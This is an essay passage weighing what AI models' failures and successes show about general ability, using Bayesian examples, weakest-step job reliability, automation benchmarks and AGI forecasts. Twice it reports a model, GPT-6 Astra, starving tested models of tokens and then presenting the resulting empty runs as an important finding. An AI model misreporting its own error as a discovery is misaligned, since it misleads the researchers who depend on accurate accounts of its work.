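The bat-and-ball problem catches people in a different way. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people, including students at leading universities, say that the ball costs 10 cents. The bat would then cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. If the ball costs *b* dollars, the right answer comes from

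*b* + (*b* + 1) = 1.10, so *b* = 0.05.

Nobody concludes that these students can't add, or that they lack general intelligence. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) asks whether it is fair to disregard such slips in people but count them against models. The philosopher Cameron Buckner uses the term "anthropofabulation" for judging other minds against an inflated picture of human ability, and argues in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* that this tendency threatens the validity of comparisons between people and AI.

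The comparison with human lapses has limits, though. The bat-and-ball problem is meant to mislead, whereas models can misread even a clock face, which is designed to be easy to read. Human lapses are also familiar and widely shared, so people already guard against them. Carpenters, for example, use rulers and don't have to rely on judgments that the Müller-Lyer illusion could distort. Users have had much less time to learn where models go wrong, and the weak points change with each release. Most people can also apply an explanation of the bat-and-ball problem the next time they need it, while correcting a model usually has no effect on its next conversation.

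The same mistake can reasonably count for more against a model than against a student, mainly because we already know that people have general ability. They hold jobs, raise children and learn new trades, so one wrong answer gives little reason to doubt that ability. Whether models have it is still disputed.

### What a medal proves

Good results call for the same caution. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that neither one success nor one failure settles whether a system has a capacity. Millière and Rathkopf compare a student who cheats in an exam with one who knows the material but fails because of nerves. They think AI researchers worry a lot about models that resemble the cheat and very little about those that resemble the nervous student.

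Cheating or memorisation can't explain the best mathematical results, because olympiad problems are new each year and nobody had a proof of VP ≠ VNP for a model to copy. A model that solves such problems has real mathematical ability, even if it works differently from a mathematician. Millière and Rathkopf similarly argue that competence at addition requires a method that works for any two numbers, rather than a table of memorised sums, but doesn't require adding the way people do.

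A medal is much weaker evidence of ability outside mathematics. Inframethodology's *Performance and Competence* summarises an argument by Rodney Brooks, the roboticist from the second section, that success at one intellectually demanding task is a sign of broad ability in a person but not in a machine. Critics of AI don't always notice that this argument also limits what they can conclude from a failure. If a model's success at mathematics tells us little about its other abilities, its failure at reading clocks may tell us little about them too.

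### How far one failure should move an estimate

Bayes' rule gives a way to put a size on this. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that current systems lack a general ability and that they don't. A new model then fails an easy task. Such a failure would be quite likely if an ability is missing, say 0.9, but also fairly likely if the model just has a local gap, say 0.6. The chance that an ability is missing becomes

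(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.60.

If the next model gets the task right, the estimate should fall. Suppose a quick repair has a probability of 0.2 if an ability is missing and 0.7 if not. Then the chance that one is missing is

(0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.7) = 0.30.

These probabilities are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend much on the exact figures. The failure changes the estimate only a little because it is likely under both explanations. The quick repair changes it more because its probability differs more between them.

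The effect on a forecast is even smaller. Suppose the same person gives general AI a 20% chance of arriving by 2030 if an ability is missing and a 60% chance if not. If they think the two cases are equally likely, their overall forecast is 40%. The failure lowers it to 36%, and the repair then raises it to 48%. Someone who moves their forecast by ten years because of one misread clock must think that a generally able system was very unlikely to fail this way, or that a missing ability would take decades to supply.

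A repair is weaker evidence of a general ability if the developer trained the model on that very question, as may have happened with the car wash, because the model is then likely to succeed even without the ability. Raising the probability of success without the ability from 0.2 to 0.6 leaves a 56% chance that the ability is missing, hardly lower than before the repair. Success on questions that nobody prepared for is much stronger evidence.

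Many failures don't necessarily make a strong case either. Ten independent failures, each with the same probabilities as the first, would raise the chance of a missing ability from 50% to 98%. But if a model misreads ten pictures for the same reason, those failures are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten.

A failure can be worth almost nothing as evidence because of how people find it. Suppose a model gets only one easy question in a thousand wrong. If users try 10,000 different questions, they will almost certainly find at least one mistake, and that mistake will spread online. The same would happen with a much worse model, so readers can't tell from the post how good the model is, but they can from its failure rate on questions chosen in advance.

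### The weakest step in a job

Even if a failure is weak evidence about general ability, it can prevent a model from doing a job on its own. Suppose a job has ten steps that must all go right, and a mistake at one step doesn't affect the chances at the others. The model gets each of nine steps right 99% of the time and the remaining step right half the time.

| | Nine strong steps | Weak step | Whole job succeeds |
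|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 99% | 50% | 46% |
| Strong steps improve | 99.9% | 50% | 50% |
| Weak step improves | 99% | 90% | 82% |

Making the strong steps ten times as reliable adds four percentage points, while fixing most of the weak step's failures adds 36. This is why a model can set benchmark records in its strong subjects yet be hardly more useful to an employer.

An employer wouldn't have to wait for the weak step to improve, though. If a person did that step correctly every time, the whole job would succeed 91% of the time. If the step used to take a tenth of the worker's day, and the model needed no help with the rest, one worker could do up to ten times as many jobs. In practice the gain would be smaller, because someone would also have to catch the remaining mistakes. So work with one weak step can still need people, but far fewer of them.

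The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports results from the Remote Labor Index, which scores AI systems only on whole freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. A project counts as automated only if human evaluators judge the AI's work to be at least as good as a paid professional's. When the benchmark came out, the best system automated 2.5% of projects. Claude Fable 5 has since reached 15.8%, compared with 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The best rate is still low, but it has risen about sixfold, partly because the researchers paired the newer models with better harnesses.

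### Testing models on Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI's test of AI models on its own office work, introduced in the previous section, shows that a model can score high on average without finishing any job. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, with work that met 65% of the criteria Epoch AI would apply to an employee's. But Epoch AI would have rejected every task or sent it back for revision if an employee had handed in the same work.

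Hong and colleagues warn that meeting 65% of the criteria doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to automation, because they may have met the easier criteria. For example, the models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. In a design task, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered graphic despite having many examples of Epoch AI's style, while a human designer made a clean, simple chart.

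A model can also average 65% and still produce no acceptable work, because acceptable work has to meet every criterion. Suppose a task has ten criteria and the model meets each one independently. If its chance on each criterion is 65%, it meets all ten only about 1% of the time. At 90% it does so 35% of the time, and at 99%, 90% of the time. Real criteria aren't independent, but the example shows that the share of acceptable work can stay near zero for a long time and then rise quickly. A low rate of finished jobs is therefore weak evidence that automation is decades away.

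Fable 5.1 could make an acceptable basic chart on the first try most of the time, so Hong and colleagues removed that task from the test, and Epoch AI now partly automates this step in its daily work. The finding that no tasks were acceptable therefore partly reflects the removal of the clearest success.

Anson Ho, a senior researcher at Epoch AI, had earlier tested whether AI could do his job. It failed every task, but he expected that to change by the end of the decade. In Hong's November results, newer models also fell short of the standard for employees, but those results came too soon after October's to show whether progress has stopped.

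### Forecasts from autumn 2026

Forecasters who know about these failures still disagree by more than a decade, partly because they are forecasting different things. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, predicts when "Minimal AGI" will arrive, meaning an AI that can do the kinds of mental task that people typically can. In November he put the chance of this happening before 2028 at over 50%, and provisionally at 65%, as Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026).

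Under Legg's definition, a system that can't do what most people can doesn't qualify as general AI, however good its mathematics is. Legg must therefore expect most of the remaining gaps to close in little more than a year. In a 2011 interview, he already gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028, so neither the successes nor the odd mistakes since then seem to have changed his mind much.

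Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind with Legg and still leads it, sets a higher standard. He wants a system with the full range of human mental abilities. As a test, he has suggested training a system only on what was known in 1911 and seeing whether it could work out general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. The Free Press Journal (2026) reported in *'It's Soon'* that Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years and is "updating nearer and nearer". The relativity test is hard, since almost everyone would fail it. But his standard also includes ordinary abilities, so a system that could only solve hard problems would not meet it. Both men work for a company that sells AI, which is a reason for some caution about their dates.

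Dwarkesh Patel's forecast has changed the most. In an earlier interview, he gave AGI a 60% chance of arriving by 2040, according to Limitless Podcast, and thought models' inability to learn on the job would hold them back. Earlier in 2026, he would still have put superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was AI's rapid progress in mathematics.

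This argument generalizes from a peak in ability, which Brooks warns against. It is more reasonable for AI research than for most other work, because a program can score many experiments on AI models automatically, much as it can check a proof. If AI could do that research, it might also find ways to repair its own weaknesses, including whatever keeps it from learning on the job. However, GPT-6 Astra's pilot experiment for Epoch AI was also AI research, and the model mistook its own error for a discovery. That was a single experiment, and a simple check for missing answers might have caught the problem. The step from AI research to every field by 2030 needs more support, because many fields have no automatic way to score results.

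Ege Erdil, whose evolutionary account of Moravec's paradox appeared in the third section, expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel published on November 27, 2026, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that self-improving AI would produce a system better than any human expert before 2029. His median estimate for full automation was 2040.

Erdil's 20% and Legg's 65% can both be reasonable, because matching a typical person is a much lower bar than beating every expert. Definitions may also partly explain the gap between Patel's 2030 and Erdil's 2040. Full automation seems to include plumbing and surgery, which depend on robots, while an AI could match a surgeon's knowledge without being able to operate.

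They also seem to disagree about how much intelligence can achieve alone. In *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, an earlier podcast with Erdil and his colleague Tamay Besiroglu, one of the two compares AI with the Industrial Revolution, which involved more horsepower but also new methods in farming, transport, law and finance, and the move from the countryside to cities. He expects very smart AI to be one part of a similarly broad change. This resembles the weakest-step argument applied to a whole economy. If it is right, full automation could still be years away even after models stop making easy mistakes, because it would have to wait for the part of the economy that changes most slowly.
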